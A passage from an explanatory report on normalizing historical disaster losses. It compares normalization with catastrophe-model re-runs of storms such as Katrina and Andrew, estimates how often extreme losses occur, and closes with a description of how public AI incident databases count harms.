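| All 18 damaged counties | 9.28 | $328 billion | $121 billion | $44 billion |

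All the results start from the same recorded loss of $524 million, which covers only buildings in the city of San Francisco. The city was already densely built in 1906 and, as with Galveston, most of the later growth was outside the area of recorded damage, in the surrounding counties. Vranes and Pielke consider the 18-county factor the most realistic because the shaking reached all those counties.

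Fire makes the estimate even less certain. The $524 million includes buildings that burned or that firefighters dynamited to stop the flames. One early estimate put the damage from shaking at only $24 million. With the six-county factor and no change in vulnerability, that would normalize to about $13 billion instead of $284 billion. The share of the loss caused by shaking is unknown because the fire destroyed the evidence of how badly the shaking had damaged each building. Normalizing the full loss assumes that a repeat would burn the same share of a much larger urban area, despite modern water supplies and firefighting.

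Earthquake losses also depend on the type of building. A wooden house often survives shaking that brings down unreinforced brick, but it burns more easily. A population count doesn't show a shift from one to the other. Vranes and Pielke use their steady percentage decline instead of measuring such changes, and they say other rates are plausible.

Comparison with a computer simulation suggests that vulnerability to earthquakes has declined faster for deaths than for damage. Adjusted for population alone, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake's 3,000 deaths become about 24,000. Including a 2% annual decline in vulnerability reduces that to about 3,300, which is within the range of 800 to 3,400 deaths in a simulated repeat of the earthquake. The simulated damage to buildings was $90–120 billion, which is closer to the result with a 1% annual decline. Vranes and Pielke suggest that US earthquake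 policy, like hurricane policy, has done more to save lives than to protect property.

If normalization worked perfectly and building practice never changed, earthquake losses should show no lasting trend. Two earthquakes, San Francisco in 1906 and Northridge, near Los Angeles, in 1994, account for over 80% of all normalized losses, and without them there is no apparent trend. Losses averaged $1.8 billion a year from 1910 to 2005. The average rises to $2.4 billion if the period starts in 1950 and to $5.7 billion if it starts in 1990, but this rise does not by itself show that the hazard is worsening.

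This is a useful warning for studies of floods and storms, where a few events also dominate the losses. It is weaker evidence that the normalization formula is accurate, because the losses vary too much for a moderate error to be detectable. The earthquake record is also poor. Vranes and Pielke estimate that at least a quarter of damaging earthquakes lack a loss figure, and high and low estimates for the same earthquake often differ by more than a factor of two.

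A later update shows how such differences can change the ranking of earthquakes by loss. Pielke (2014), in *Normalized US Earthquake Damage*, estimates the 1906 earthquake's normalized loss in 2014 at $345 billion, about 22% above the 2005 figure. But the estimate for the 1964 Alaska earthquake more than doubled, from $16.9 billion to $38.9 billion, and Alaska replaced Northridge, previously estimated at $87 billion, in second place. The update probably used different recorded losses. EM-DAT gives $1.02 billion for Alaska, nearly twice the earlier starting figure, and $16.5 billion for Northridge, about a third of the earlier one. Rescaling the earlier estimates to these losses and adding 22% for growth gives about $39 billion for Alaska and $37 billion for Northridge, which matches the new order.

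### Australia, China and the world

Insurance records reduce the confusion over what a loss includes. Ryan Crompton and John McAneney's 2008 study of Australian weather disasters from 1967 to 2006 used insured losses and adjusted them for the rising value of homes instead of national wealth, which ties the adjustment more closely to what insurers pay for. Like McAneney's 2019 study, it also reduced older cyclone losses to reflect stricter building rules. It found no trend in the adjusted losses. But insured losses exclude uninsured damage, so they are a poor measure of total damage where few people have insurance.

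Chen, Leckebusch and colleagues (2018), in *Hazard Footprint-Based Normalization of Economic Losses from Tropical Cyclones in China*, improved the estimate of exposure by using rainfall and wind measurements to map the area each cyclone affected. For a storm like Harvey, this area would include places that flooded far from landfall. They then adjusted each cyclone's loss for inflation and for growth in population and GDP per person in the affected area. Losses adjusted only for inflation rose significantly between 1983 and 2015, but the normalized losses showed no significant trend.

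The Chinese method needs dense weather records, and its precision is limited by that of the loss data it adjusts. The researchers had provincial loss data only from 1999 onward, so they had to use national totals for the longer series. Even with a detailed footprint, they couldn't tell which part of the country suffered the damage in a national total.

Neumayer and Barthel (2011), in *Normalizing economic loss from natural disasters*, raised a different objection: the standard method adjusts for changes in wealth over time but not for differences in wealth between places, so normalized losses rise if storms happen to hit more cities in later years. They proposed dividing each loss by the wealth in the affected area. Grinsted later took a similar approach with the area of total destruction, as did Formetta and Feyen with their loss rate.

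The alternative method is better suited to detecting a change in the hazard, but it requires a good estimate of the affected area, which global databases rarely provide. Neumayer and Barthel therefore applied both methods to losses from 1980 to 2009. Neither showed an increasing trend, whether globally, by region or by type of disaster. The absence of a rise is more striking because better reporting should have increased the recorded losses. However, they could not adjust for any fall in vulnerability, which would have reduced losses.

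### Separating the hazard from the record

Some of the differences between these results are physical. In Mediterranean countries, normalized flood losses have fallen significantly since 1950, while the rest of Europe shows no clear trend or a rise. Similarly, the 2025 study by Paprotny and colleagues found that changes in climate increased flood impacts in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway, and reduced them in Spain, Portugal, Bulgaria and Serbia. A flat total for Europe can therefore hide opposite changes in the north and south. Earthquake trends are unstable mostly for physical reasons too, since even perfect records would contain only a few large urban earthquakes per century.

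Europe's flood losses show a rise since 1870 even after normalization, but most of that rise disappears when researchers fill in missing losses, so it probably comes from incomplete records. Incomplete records probably also explain much of the apparent growth in the number of floods. Italy and Spain account for about half the floods in the first version of the HANZE database, mainly because they have public flood archives, and Germany and the Netherlands may have had many more small floods than the database shows.

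The two causes are harder to separate for the jump in European losses after 2020. Severe floods did occur in 2021, 2023 and 2024, but the losses recorded for 2022 depend heavily on how the agency counted the costs of heat and drought. Researchers could test this by normalizing each hazard separately, measuring flood losses against property on flood-prone land and drought losses against the value of crops.

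## Running old events through today's catastrophe models

Instead of normalizing the recorded loss, analysts can re-run the old event in a catastrophe model. The model recreates the event's wind, water or shaking and calculates the damage to today's buildings without using the recorded loss. A re-run can account for stronger buildings and better defences, but it needs far more data than normalization, and outsiders can rarely check the result.

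### The steps of a re-run

Hurricane models normally begin by estimating how likely each storm is. Re-running a past storm skips this step because the storm has already happened, which avoids one of the largest sources of error. Collins and Lowe suggest that a faulty damage curve might change a property's expected loss by 20%, while a wrong estimate of how often hurricanes make landfall might change it by 200%.

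The modeler first reconstructs the hazard's strength at each place in the event's footprint. Few wind readings exist for early hurricanes, so the modeler has to calculate most of these values from the storm's track, size and central pressure. Normalization doesn't require this step because the recorded loss already reflects the effects of wind and water. It uses the storm's position and size only to choose counties. This is an advantage when the damage report is better than the weather data.

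The modeler then lays the map over a database of current property. For its re-run of Katrina, *15 years after Katrina* (2020), the reinsurer Swiss Re used a database representing all insured homes, businesses, factories and vehicles in the United States, with assumptions about their insured values. If such a database leaves out a quarter of the property in a storm's path, the modeled loss will be about a quarter too low. Normalization, by contrast, uses only the growth in people or homes, so a census that always missed a quarter of homes would cause no error.

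Next, the modeler applies damage curves, which give the share of value that each type of building loses at a given strength of wind, water or shaking. The standard normalization formulas don't include this step.

The modeler then raises repair costs to allow for demand surge. Verisk, the parent company of AIR Worldwide, lists demand surge among four reasons its estimate of average yearly insured catastrophe losses worldwide has risen (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers must brace for $171 billion in annual cat losses, study finds*). Normalization instead scales up whatever surge the original loss included.

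The modeler finally applies deductibles, policy limits and the share of owners with cover to estimate what insurers would pay. Verisk uses a separate share for each type of hazard. This matters most for floods, because standard US home policies exclude them and five out of six homes have no flood insurance. The usual normalization formulas estimate total damage, so they leave insurance out. Collins and Lowe's original dataset included it, but used a single national index of the share of losses insured, which rose from 21% in 1950 to 55% in 1995.

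The invented town from earlier shows how the steps combine. It now has 20,000 houses worth $100,000 each, and the old storm's normalized loss is $100 million. Suppose 5,000 of the houses meet a strict building code and would lose 2% of their value instead of 5%. Repair costs rise by 10% after the storm, and each owner pays the first $1,000.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damage to 15,000 older houses | $75 million |
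| Damage to 5,000 newer houses | $10 million |
| Demand surge | $8.5 million |
| Total damage | $93.5 million |
| Paid by owners | $20 million |
| Paid by insurers | $73.5 million |

The normalized loss of $100 million should be compared with the re-run's total loss of $93.5 million. Modelers usually publish only the insured loss, which can make the re-run's result look much lower than the normalized loss even when the two totals are close.

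### Katrina and the levees

Swiss Re's 2020 re-run of Hurricane Katrina kept the 2005 wind and storm surge but updated the property, buildings and flood defences. Swiss Re estimated that private insurers would pay $60 billion and that the total cost "could likely exceed" $175 billion. Muller and colleagues normalize Katrina's losses to $234 billion for 2022.

Muller and colleagues attribute the gap to the new flood defences and to what they call small increases in prices and wealth between 2020 and 2022. They don't say how much each contributed, but a rough calculation suggests the increases were not so small. Between 2018 and 2022, growth raised normalized losses by roughly 25%. If that growth was even across the four years, Katrina's normalized loss for 2020 would be about $209 billion. If it all came in the last two years, when inflation was the highest in almost four decades, the figure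 would be $187 billion. Growth therefore accounts for $25 billion to $47 billion of the gap, leaving $12 billion to $34 billion for the flood defences and everything else.

Katrina's recorded loss includes the flooding of about 80% of New Orleans after flood walls and levees failed. Multiplying that loss by growth in exposure assumes that the defenses would fail again. The city has since gained a $14.6 billion system of barriers, walls and pumps, completed in 2011 and designed for a surge expected once in 100 years.

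A difference of $12 billion to $34 billion looks small for such a large improvement in the defences. Suppose a repeat in 2020 would have cost $200 billion if the defences failed and $100 billion if they held. An average of $175 billion would then imply a 75% chance of failure, which is hard to believe for a new system. The difference may be small because the levee failures caused less than half of the original loss, or because higher repair costs offset some of the benefit.

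The way Swiss Re estimated the total may also explain this. In 2005, Katrina cost about three times what private insurers paid for damage on land, $125 billion compared with $41 billion. Applying the same ratio to the $60 billion gives $183 billion, close to Swiss Re's figure. If Swiss Re did something like this, its total still includes uninsured flood damage in about the same proportion as in 2005. Better levees would barely lower that total, because it would be scaled up from private insured losses, and private home policies cover wind but exclude flooding.

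Swiss Re's *Hurricane Katrina*, published for the storm's twentieth anniversary, estimates that a repeat would cause an insured loss of close to $100 billion, slightly below the original loss of $105 billion, both in 2024 prices. The 2020 re-run gave $60 billion, above the inflation-adjusted original of $54 billion. Both results can be right, because the newer comparison appears to include federal flood insurance, which the $60 billion left out, and stronger levees reduce flood claims the most. Swiss Re attributes the lower loss mainly to the new defences. Stricter building codes and a smaller population also reduced it, but construction and repair costs have risen faster than inflation, according to Swiss Re's *Natcat 2025*.

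A re-run can also leave out damage that nobody thought to model. In 2005, catastrophe models overestimated the strength of the levees, underestimated the commercial property at risk and did not fully account for storm surge, according to Insurance Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025). A model with those faults would have greatly underestimated the loss from a storm like Katrina. A recorded loss can include unexpected damage, as long as somebody counted it.

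### One storm, many possible losses

Modelers use the term secondary uncertainty for the range of losses a single event could cause. Primary uncertainty concerns whether and how often the event happens. Katrina's recorded loss, which reflects the levee failures, is a bad outcome from a wide range of possible ones. Other storms may have cost less than they easily could have.

A model can estimate the whole range of possible outcomes, while normalization scales up the one that occurred. Luck would tend to even out over hundreds of storms of similar size, but it may not in the hurricane record, because a handful of storms caused so much of the damage.

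The path of a storm can matter even more. Changing the path makes it a different event, so this isn't secondary uncertainty, but a normalized loss leaves out both. Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 30 km south of Miami in 1992 and caused a loss of about $20 billion. Willoughby and colleagues describe a simple calculation, based on a news article from that year, that moves Andrew's pattern of damage north over the property that existed at the time. It gives a loss of $62 billion if Andrew had struck where the 1926 Miami hurricane did.

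The $62 billion is reasonably close to Pielke and Landsea's estimate of $72 billion for the 1926 storm, normalized to 1995. But the $20 billion for Andrew was a contemporary estimate. Starting from Pielke and Landsea's later total of $30 billion would raise the displaced loss to $93 billion.

Willoughby and colleagues also scale the $62 billion to 2018 and get $315 billion, which they use to argue that their $243 billion for the 1926 hurricane is reasonable or even too low. They describe the scaling as proportional to GDP, but $315 billion matches growth of 6.45% a year, their average rate for 1900 to 2022. US GDP only about tripled between 1992 and 2018, so scaling by GDP would give a little under $200 billion. The 1926 hurricane was much larger than Andrew, so $243 billion may still be right, but the corrected comparison doesn't suggest that it is too low.

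Full catastrophe models also show how much Andrew's path mattered. Insurance Journal (2017) and PropertyCasualty360 (2017) report Swiss Re's re-runs for that year, and Business Insurance reports one by AIR. Insurance Journal's *Historical U.S. Hurricanes* (2012) covers re-runs by Karen Clark & Co. Clark, who argued for simulation in 1986, co-founded the firm.

| Storm | Modeler and year | Insured loss if repeated |
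|---|---|---|
| Andrew, original track | Swiss Re, 2017 | $50–60 billion |
| Similar storm, 8 miles farther north | AIR, 2017 | over $138 billion |
| Andrew, about 20 miles farther north | Swiss Re, 2017 | $60–180 billion |
| Great Miami hurricane of 1926 | Swiss Re, 2017 | $122 billion |
| Great Miami hurricane of 1926 | Karen Clark & Co., 2012 | $125 billion |

The top of Swiss Re's range for Andrew over Miami is three times the bottom, even though the storm's strength and landfall are fixed. Models can differ from one another, so the gap between the AIR estimate and Swiss Re's figure for the original track may not be due only to the eight-mile difference in track. The estimates also go out of date quickly. By 2026, major modelers put the insured loss from Andrew on its original track at $70 billion to $100 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026).

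In *Volatility in Tropical Cyclone Losses*, Emanuel and Dixon (2026) simulated many hurricanes over property in the eastern United States to see why losses vary so much. Differences in the weather and the uneven spread of property both contributed substantially, while the number of storms that formed each year mattered relatively little. A century of landfalls includes only a few of the paths that storms could have taken, so normalized losses may not reflect the most damaging paths.

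### Using each method to check the other

Collins and Lowe built their normalized dataset so that people outside the modeling companies could check hurricane models. Some regulators had refused to let insurers set prices with models that the regulators could not verify. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* proposed a stricter test, borrowed from weather forecasting. In the 1880s, a forecaster who predicted each day whether there would be a tornado was right 96.6% of the time, but he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always predicted "no tornado". By the same reasoning, a catastrophe model shows skill only if it comes closer to the actual loss than an estimate based on losses from similar past storms, normalized to the present.

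The same paper compared AIR's re-runs of hurricanes from 1952 to 1995 with normalized losses. The modeled insured losses were 56% of the normalized total losses. Insurers had covered about half of the damage in recent hurricanes, so the two methods agreed fairly well.

Normalized losses and model results can agree in total but differ widely for individual storms. Collins and Lowe compared normalized losses from the 50 costliest hurricanes of the twentieth century with results from a hypothetical model meant to represent those in use. The two estimates differed by more than 50% for 18 of the storms. Sixteen of those 18 struck before insurers' loss estimates began in 1949, and the damage reports and wind data from that earlier period were poor.

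Checks like these are informative only if the two estimates are independent. Swiss Re's re-run of the 1926 hurricane meets this condition reasonably well, because it starts from the storm's wind, while normalization starts from the damage reported in 1926. Swiss Re estimated insured losses of $122 billion and assumed that insurers would cover 60% of the cost, which gives a total of about $200 billion. Weinkle and colleagues normalized the 1926 loss to 2018 and got $208 billion using housing units and $236 billion using population. How closely the estimates match depends on the assumed insured share, since a 50% share would raise the re-run's total to $244 billion.

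Collins and Lowe's storm totals are a fairer test of a catastrophe model than their county figures, because the totals come from reported losses. The county figures came partly from a hurricane model, so they are not an independent check. Another model with similar wind and damage calculations would tend to agree with them.

A modeling company can also end up checking its model against itself. According to RMS's *Principles of Model Validation* (2012), the company compares its re-runs with normalized insured losses only for the last 20 to 25 years, because it considers older losses too uncertain. If the model passes this and other tests, RMS uses its re-runs of 110 years of hurricanes in place of the missing loss record. It then compares their average loss with that of the model's simulated storms.

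Both averages depend on the same property database and damage curves. If the curves gave only half the true damage from the strongest winds, both averages would be too low but could still agree. The comparison can show whether the simulated storms resemble real ones in number, strength and location, but it cannot confirm the dollar amounts. Confidence in those amounts depends on the earlier tests against insurance claims.

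Re-running an earthquake takes the same steps as re-running a hurricane, but with a map of shaking instead of wind and separate damage curves for wood and brick buildings. For the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, Vranes and Pielke's normalized losses for the wider Bay Area are about three times the damage in a simulated repeat assuming vulnerability has not changed, but roughly match it assuming vulnerability fell by 1% a year. The simulation is good evidence that buildings have become less vulnerable. But it would be circular to choose the 1% rate because it fits the simulation and then use the match to show that the normalized loss is right.

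### Old weather in a warmer climate

A re-run updates what the event hits but normally leaves the event itself unchanged. Swiss Re's main estimate for Katrina uses the 2005 storm surge, although the sea near New Orleans has risen since then. The company also modeled Katrina with the sea six inches higher or the winds 5 mph faster. These changes raised the estimated insured loss from $60 billion to as much as $65 billion, and the total loss could reach $200 billion.

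These increases are smaller than Nordhaus's eighth-power rule would suggest. Katrina came ashore with winds of 125 mph, so an extra 5 mph would raise the damage by 37% under that rule, but it raises the insured loss by at most 8% in Swiss Re's model. Swiss Re changed only the wind speed of one storm, whereas Nordhaus compared different storms, and the stronger ones may also have differed in size or surge.

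Verisk bases its simulated events on what it calls the "near-present climate," according to Howard (2026), in *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*. To test a warmer climate, modelers can make each storm in a simulated set stronger or make the strong storms more frequent. Insurers often change the frequencies because existing software makes this easier. Sturgeon, Wilkie and Phibbs (2026), in *Are Frequency Adjustments Underestimating the Impact of Climate Change on Hurricane Loss?*, tested whether this shortcut gives the right losses.

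Researchers raised the wind speeds of simulated US hurricanes until major hurricanes were 20% more common, and calculated the resulting losses. They then tried to match those losses with the original storms by changing only how often each one occurred, keeping the total number of storms the same. Adjusting the frequencies by broad category, such as major and minor hurricanes, gave significantly lower losses. Adjusting them by narrower wind-speed bands generally gave a closer match, and adjusting each storm separately gave the closest.

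If storms' winds strengthen, raising the frequency of all major hurricanes by the same percentage adds too few of the most destructive ones, because their frequency increases more. Suppose the frequency of storms falls exponentially as wind speed rises. If every storm's wind speed increases by the same percentage and major hurricanes become 20% more common, Category 5 hurricanes become about 29% more common.

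Even adjusting each storm's frequency separately cannot produce winds stronger than those already in the set. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore recommend this method only when a modeler cannot change the wind speeds directly. For a re-run of a single storm like Katrina, changing the frequency would not affect the loss, so a modeler has to change the storm itself.

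## Estimating how often very large losses occur

Normalization puts more than a century of losses on one scale, so researchers can use the record to estimate how often, on average, a loss of at least a given size would occur today. Insurers need this rate, called the exceedance frequency, to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy.

The simplest way to estimate how often very large losses occur is to count the years in which losses exceeded a threshold. In the 2018 study by Weinkle and colleagues, normalized US hurricane losses exceeded $10 billion in 36 of the 118 years from 1900 to 2017, or about 30%. They exceeded $50 billion in 12 years and $100 billion in five, or about one year in 24.

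Five years above $100 billion are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If every year had the same chance of passing $100 billion, the count would be consistent with a chance from 1.4% to 9.6% (a 95% range), or between one year in 72 and one year in 10. For $10 billion the range is proportionally much narrower, from 22% to 40%.

Modest errors can also move a year across the $100 billion threshold. A single storm exceeded it in 1915 and another did in 1992, with normalized losses of $110 billion and $106 billion. In 1944 and 2017, the two costliest storms in each year added up to about $93 billion, just short of the threshold. Starting from the official loss for Harvey would put 2017 well over it.

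Muller and colleagues list nine storms with losses above $100 billion in 2022 conditions. The 2018 study has only five, after allowing for growth of about 25% between 2018 and 2022. Only one of the nine, Ian, happened too late to be in the 2018 study, so most of the difference comes from the choice of starting losses and counties.

### A power law for the costliest storms

To estimate the frequency of losses that few storms have reached, researchers fit a curve to the largest ones. Willoughby and colleagues fitted a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, to the 20 costliest storms from 1900 to 2022. Each of these cost at least $31.1 billion in 2018 conditions, and one struck about every six years. Written as a frequency, the curve is:

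storms per year costing at least L = (20 ÷ 123) × (31.1 ÷ L)^1.43

where L is in billions of dollars. The exponent, 1.43, sets how quickly storms become rarer as losses rise. Each doubling of the loss makes them 2^1.43, or 2.7, times as rare.

For a $200 billion storm, 31.1 ÷ 200 is 0.156, and raising this to the power 1.43 gives 0.070. Multiplying by 20 ÷ 123 gives 0.0114 storms a year, or one in about 88 years.

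The true figure could be very different. An exponent fitted to 20 losses has a standard error of roughly 1.43 ÷ √20, or 0.32, so values from about 0.8 to 2.1 are plausible. With exponents in that range, a $200 billion storm would occur anywhere from once in 27 years to once in 300 years.

### Why extending the curve is unsafe

A power law is not the only curve that fits these storms. With an exponential tail, frequency falls by the same proportion for each additional billion dollars, instead of for each doubling. The 20 losses average about $84 billion, which is $53 billion above the threshold, and an exponential curve with that average halves the frequency every $37 billion. (Willoughby and colleagues give the 20 storms' total as $1,863 billion, but their other figures imply about $1,683 billion, so two digits have probably changed places.)

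The table compares both curves with the number of storms in the data.

| Loss of at least, $ billion (2018) | Storms, 1900–2022 | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 73.4 | 10 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 121 | 5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 172 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 243 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The exponential curve fits the data better in the middle of the range, and the power law fits better at the top, where there is only one storm. Their estimates differ by less than a factor of two at $200 billion, where the power law gives one storm in 88 years and the exponential gives one in about 150. At $500 billion, the power law gives one in about 330 years and the exponential gives one in more than 40,000. No storm in the data comes close to $500 billion, so the data can't show which estimate is more accurate.

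Losses also have a physical limit, but a power law assigns some probability to a loss of any size. This one gives a $1 trillion storm about every 880 years. Claims Journal's *100 Years After Miami Hurricane, Similar Storm Would Top $200B in Losses* (2026) reports a Swiss Re estimate that more than two million homes in the Miami area face at least a moderate risk of wind damage, and that rebuilding them all would cost over $600 billion. A storm could also destroy offices, roads and the contents of homes, but to cause a trillion-dollar loss it would still have to destroy almost all of a very large city or severely damage several.

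*The full-tails gamma distribution applied to model extreme values* (2012) makes the same point more generally: a loss cannot exceed the value of the whole economy, so the probability of larger losses must eventually fall faster than a power law predicts. For North Atlantic tropical cyclones from 1966 to 2009, a statistical test rejected a pure power law (p < 0.001), and a curve that falls more steeply at the end fitted better. Those data cover cyclones across the ocean, so they are only indirect evidence about damage in the United States. For US hurricane damage, Conte and Kelly (2021) describe earlier work that tried a normal distribution, whose tail falls very quickly, and a generalized Pareto distribution, whose tail can be as heavy as a power law's.

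### How growth changes the frequency

The power law leads to a simple rule for growth. Suppose that growth in exposure multiplies every storm's loss by k. A storm will then cost at least L if it would previously have cost at least L ÷ k. Putting L ÷ k into the formula gives:

new frequency = k^1.43 × old frequency

If every loss doubles, storms with losses above any fixed amount become 2.7 times as common, and a $200 billion storm occurs about once in 33 years instead of once in 88. The 25% growth between 2018 and 2022 would by itself raise the frequency to once in 64 years.

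Swiss Re's re-runs of the 1926 Miami hurricane suggest how fast the frequency of losses above a fixed amount can rise. In 2017 the company estimated that a repeat would cause $122 billion in insured losses, and Claims Journal reports a new estimate of about $200 billion, 64% higher. If all insured hurricane losses had grown that much and followed the same power law, insured losses above any fixed amount would have become twice as frequent in nine years. Some of the increase in the estimate may come from changes to Swiss Re's model.

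The rule works only if the power law holds all the way from L ÷ k to L. With a thinner tail, huge losses are rarer, but their frequency is more sensitive to growth. Under the exponential curve, for example, doubling every loss makes a $200 billion storm 6.6 times as common, compared with 2.7 times under the power law, and the multiplier keeps rising for larger losses.

Growth must also raise every loss by the same factor. If half the storms hit places where losses have tripled and half hit places where losses haven't changed, the average loss doubles, but very large losses become 2.9 times as frequent. This is a bigger increase than if every loss had doubled, because the additional large losses in the fast-growing places more than offset the lack of growth elsewhere.

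Estimating how growth in exposure changes the frequency of very large losses requires assuming that the storms and the strength of buildings stay the same, and that losses rise in proportion to exposure. If the elasticity of losses with respect to exposure is 0.8 instead of 1, doubling exposure multiplies losses by only 1.74 and the frequency of losses above a given large amount by 2.2.

Finally, the growth must take place where storms already do damage. Suppose a second city, identical to the first, is built on an empty stretch of coast that storms hit equally often, and no storm hits both cities. Exposure doubles, but each storm costs the same as before. Twice as many storms cause damage, so the frequency of large losses doubles, whatever the exponent. On real coasts, existing towns add property and new towns are also built on empty land.

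### How much one storm matters

A count of the very largest losses can depend entirely on the estimate for one storm. In the 2018 study, only the 1926 Miami hurricane has a loss above $200 billion. Muller and colleagues' lower figure for that storm, $207 billion by the population method, is about $166 billion in 2018 conditions. With that figure, the count falls from one storm to none, and a frequency estimated from the count alone would be zero.

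A fitted curve gives a steadier estimate. For a power law, the standard estimate of the exponent is the number of storms divided by the sum of ln(loss ÷ threshold). Taking logarithms limits the influence of the largest loss. The table shows this estimate for the 14 storms above $31.1 billion in the population-based list by Weinkle and colleagues, first with the original losses and then with a few of them changed.

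| Change to the data | Exponent | Years between $200 billion storms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 80 |
| Miami 1926 lowered to $166 billion | 1.25 | 86 |
| Miami 1926 and Galveston 1900 both lowered to match Muller and colleagues | 1.38 | 110 |
| Miami 1926 removed | 1.36 | 114 |
| Katrina and Harvey raised to match official losses | 1.10 | 65 |

The results range from 65 to 114 years. This is a large spread for an insurer setting a price, but much smaller than the uncertainty from having so few storms. Errors shared by many storms would be more serious, because they would not average out.

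The estimate for Miami is still changing. Mooney, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023*, extended the record to 201 storms and weighted counties by area, as Mooney had done in 2025. Their estimate for Miami is again higher than those for Katrina and Harvey, about a year and a half after several of the same researchers ranked Katrina first.

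### Testing the curves on later storms

Fitting curves to losses from older storms and checking them against newer ones could show which shape is best. Adjieteh and Brazauskas (2026) did this in *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation*, using normalized losses from Muller and colleagues. They fitted five curves to losses from the 32 storms in that dataset from 1900 to 1999, then compared the results with the 22 from 2000 to 2022.

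To limit the effect of extreme values, the method fits each curve only to losses between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the exact losses from the three costliest storms make no difference. An error in the Miami estimate would therefore have little effect, but the estimated chance of an extreme loss depends heavily on which curve the researcher chooses.

All five curves passed a test of fit to the older storms. The table gives the chance that the loss from a storm on the list exceeds each amount under 2022 conditions, using the population method.

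| | Over $50 billion | Over $100 billion | Over $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 37% | 13% | 2.7% |
| Log-logistic | 37% | 13% | 3.7% |
| Log-Laplace | 37% | 15% | 6.2% |
| Log-Gumbel | 35% | 16% | 6.8% |
| Log-Cauchy | 38% | 18% | 11.0% |
| Actual share, 2000–2022 | 41% | 18% | 4.5% |

The curves nearly agree at $50 billion, where there are plenty of storms to fit, but differ by a factor of four at $200 billion. Adjieteh and Brazauskas judge the log-Gumbel and log-Laplace curves the most effective overall. However, the later storms provide little evidence for choosing among the five curves. Among 22 storms, the curves predict an average of 0.6 to 2.4 with losses above $200 billion. There was one, Katrina, and that count would be unsurprising under any of the five.

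Adjieteh and Brazauskas also treat the reasonable match as support for the view that losses show no trend, a conclusion they attribute to Muller and colleagues. But Muller and colleagues did not fit a trend line, and the sentence quoted from them describes the results of Weinkle and colleagues.

The test would in any case miss a trend in how often listed storms occur, because it compares only the share of them that exceed an amount. The list has 32 storms from a hundred years and 22 from the next 23, so they were about three times as frequent in the later period. Fuller damage records and a warm Atlantic may explain much of this increase, but the choice of period affects the estimates as much as the choice of curve. At the earlier rate, the five curves give one storm above $200 billion every 28 to 116 years, compared with every 10 to 39 years at the later rate.

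### Simulating many centuries

Even a perfect record of one century would leave the frequency uncertain. Suppose a $200 billion storm strikes once in 88 years on average. A hundred-year record would then have roughly a one-in-three chance each of containing no such storms, exactly one, or two or more. Researchers using these different records would reach very different estimates of the same risk.

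Simulation can produce loss series much longer than the historical record. Emanuel (2024), in *The Changing Tropical Cyclone Risk Landscape*, described 10,000 simulated series of yearly wind damage, each 1,000 years long, for US coastal property worth $1.8 trillion. The losses varied so much from year to year that they would hide any plausible effect of climate change for at least 50 years.

In November 2026, Emanuel and Dixon reported that simulated yearly losses have "slim" tails, meaning that the probability of larger losses falls almost exponentially. If so, extending a power law would greatly overstate how often the most extreme losses occur. But the two tails could differ simply because they describe different losses. Emanuel and Dixon simulated only wind damage and added up each year's storms, while Willoughby and colleagues fitted their power law to the total damage from single storms,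 including floods and surge.

Emanuel and Dixon conclude that historical losses alone cannot give accurate estimates of hurricane risk, because the records are short and the climate is changing. They recommend moving to physical models. Their simulations reproduce earlier estimates of yearly losses from historical records, but this may be a weaker check than it seems. In a conference abstract about the work, they say their property data return "a reasonable average annual loss" for Atlantic hurricanes. To judge what is reasonable, they would need a separate estimate of the average, such as one from past losses or another model.

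## What AI incident records count and what they miss

Researchers who normalize hurricane losses have a list of nearly every costly storm since 1900, with damage figures for most of them. Public databases of AI incidents are much less complete and rarely quantify the harm. An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did, but the exact definition varies between databases. Most entries come from news stories, so a count can rise because of more reporting as well as more harm, as in the disaster database EM-DAT.

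### The main public records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened much the same way without the AI. A near harm requires an outside intervention. An event in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

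*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions, and that most of those who described their methods just passed on articles they had come across.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the database listed just over 750 incidents in September 2024. By late November 2026, its highest incident number was at least 1836. The actual count of incidents is slightly lower because editors merge duplicates.

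| Period | New incident numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–late November 2026 | at least 218 | about 56 |

The first row comes from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the next three come from the February, May and August 2026 roundups. The last row is based on the highest number in the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*.

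The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and mostly automated record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It counts an event as an incident if AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards or neither.

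When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor earlier in 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-September, the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards combined. Using that total as a count of harms would include thousands of events that had not yet harmed anyone.

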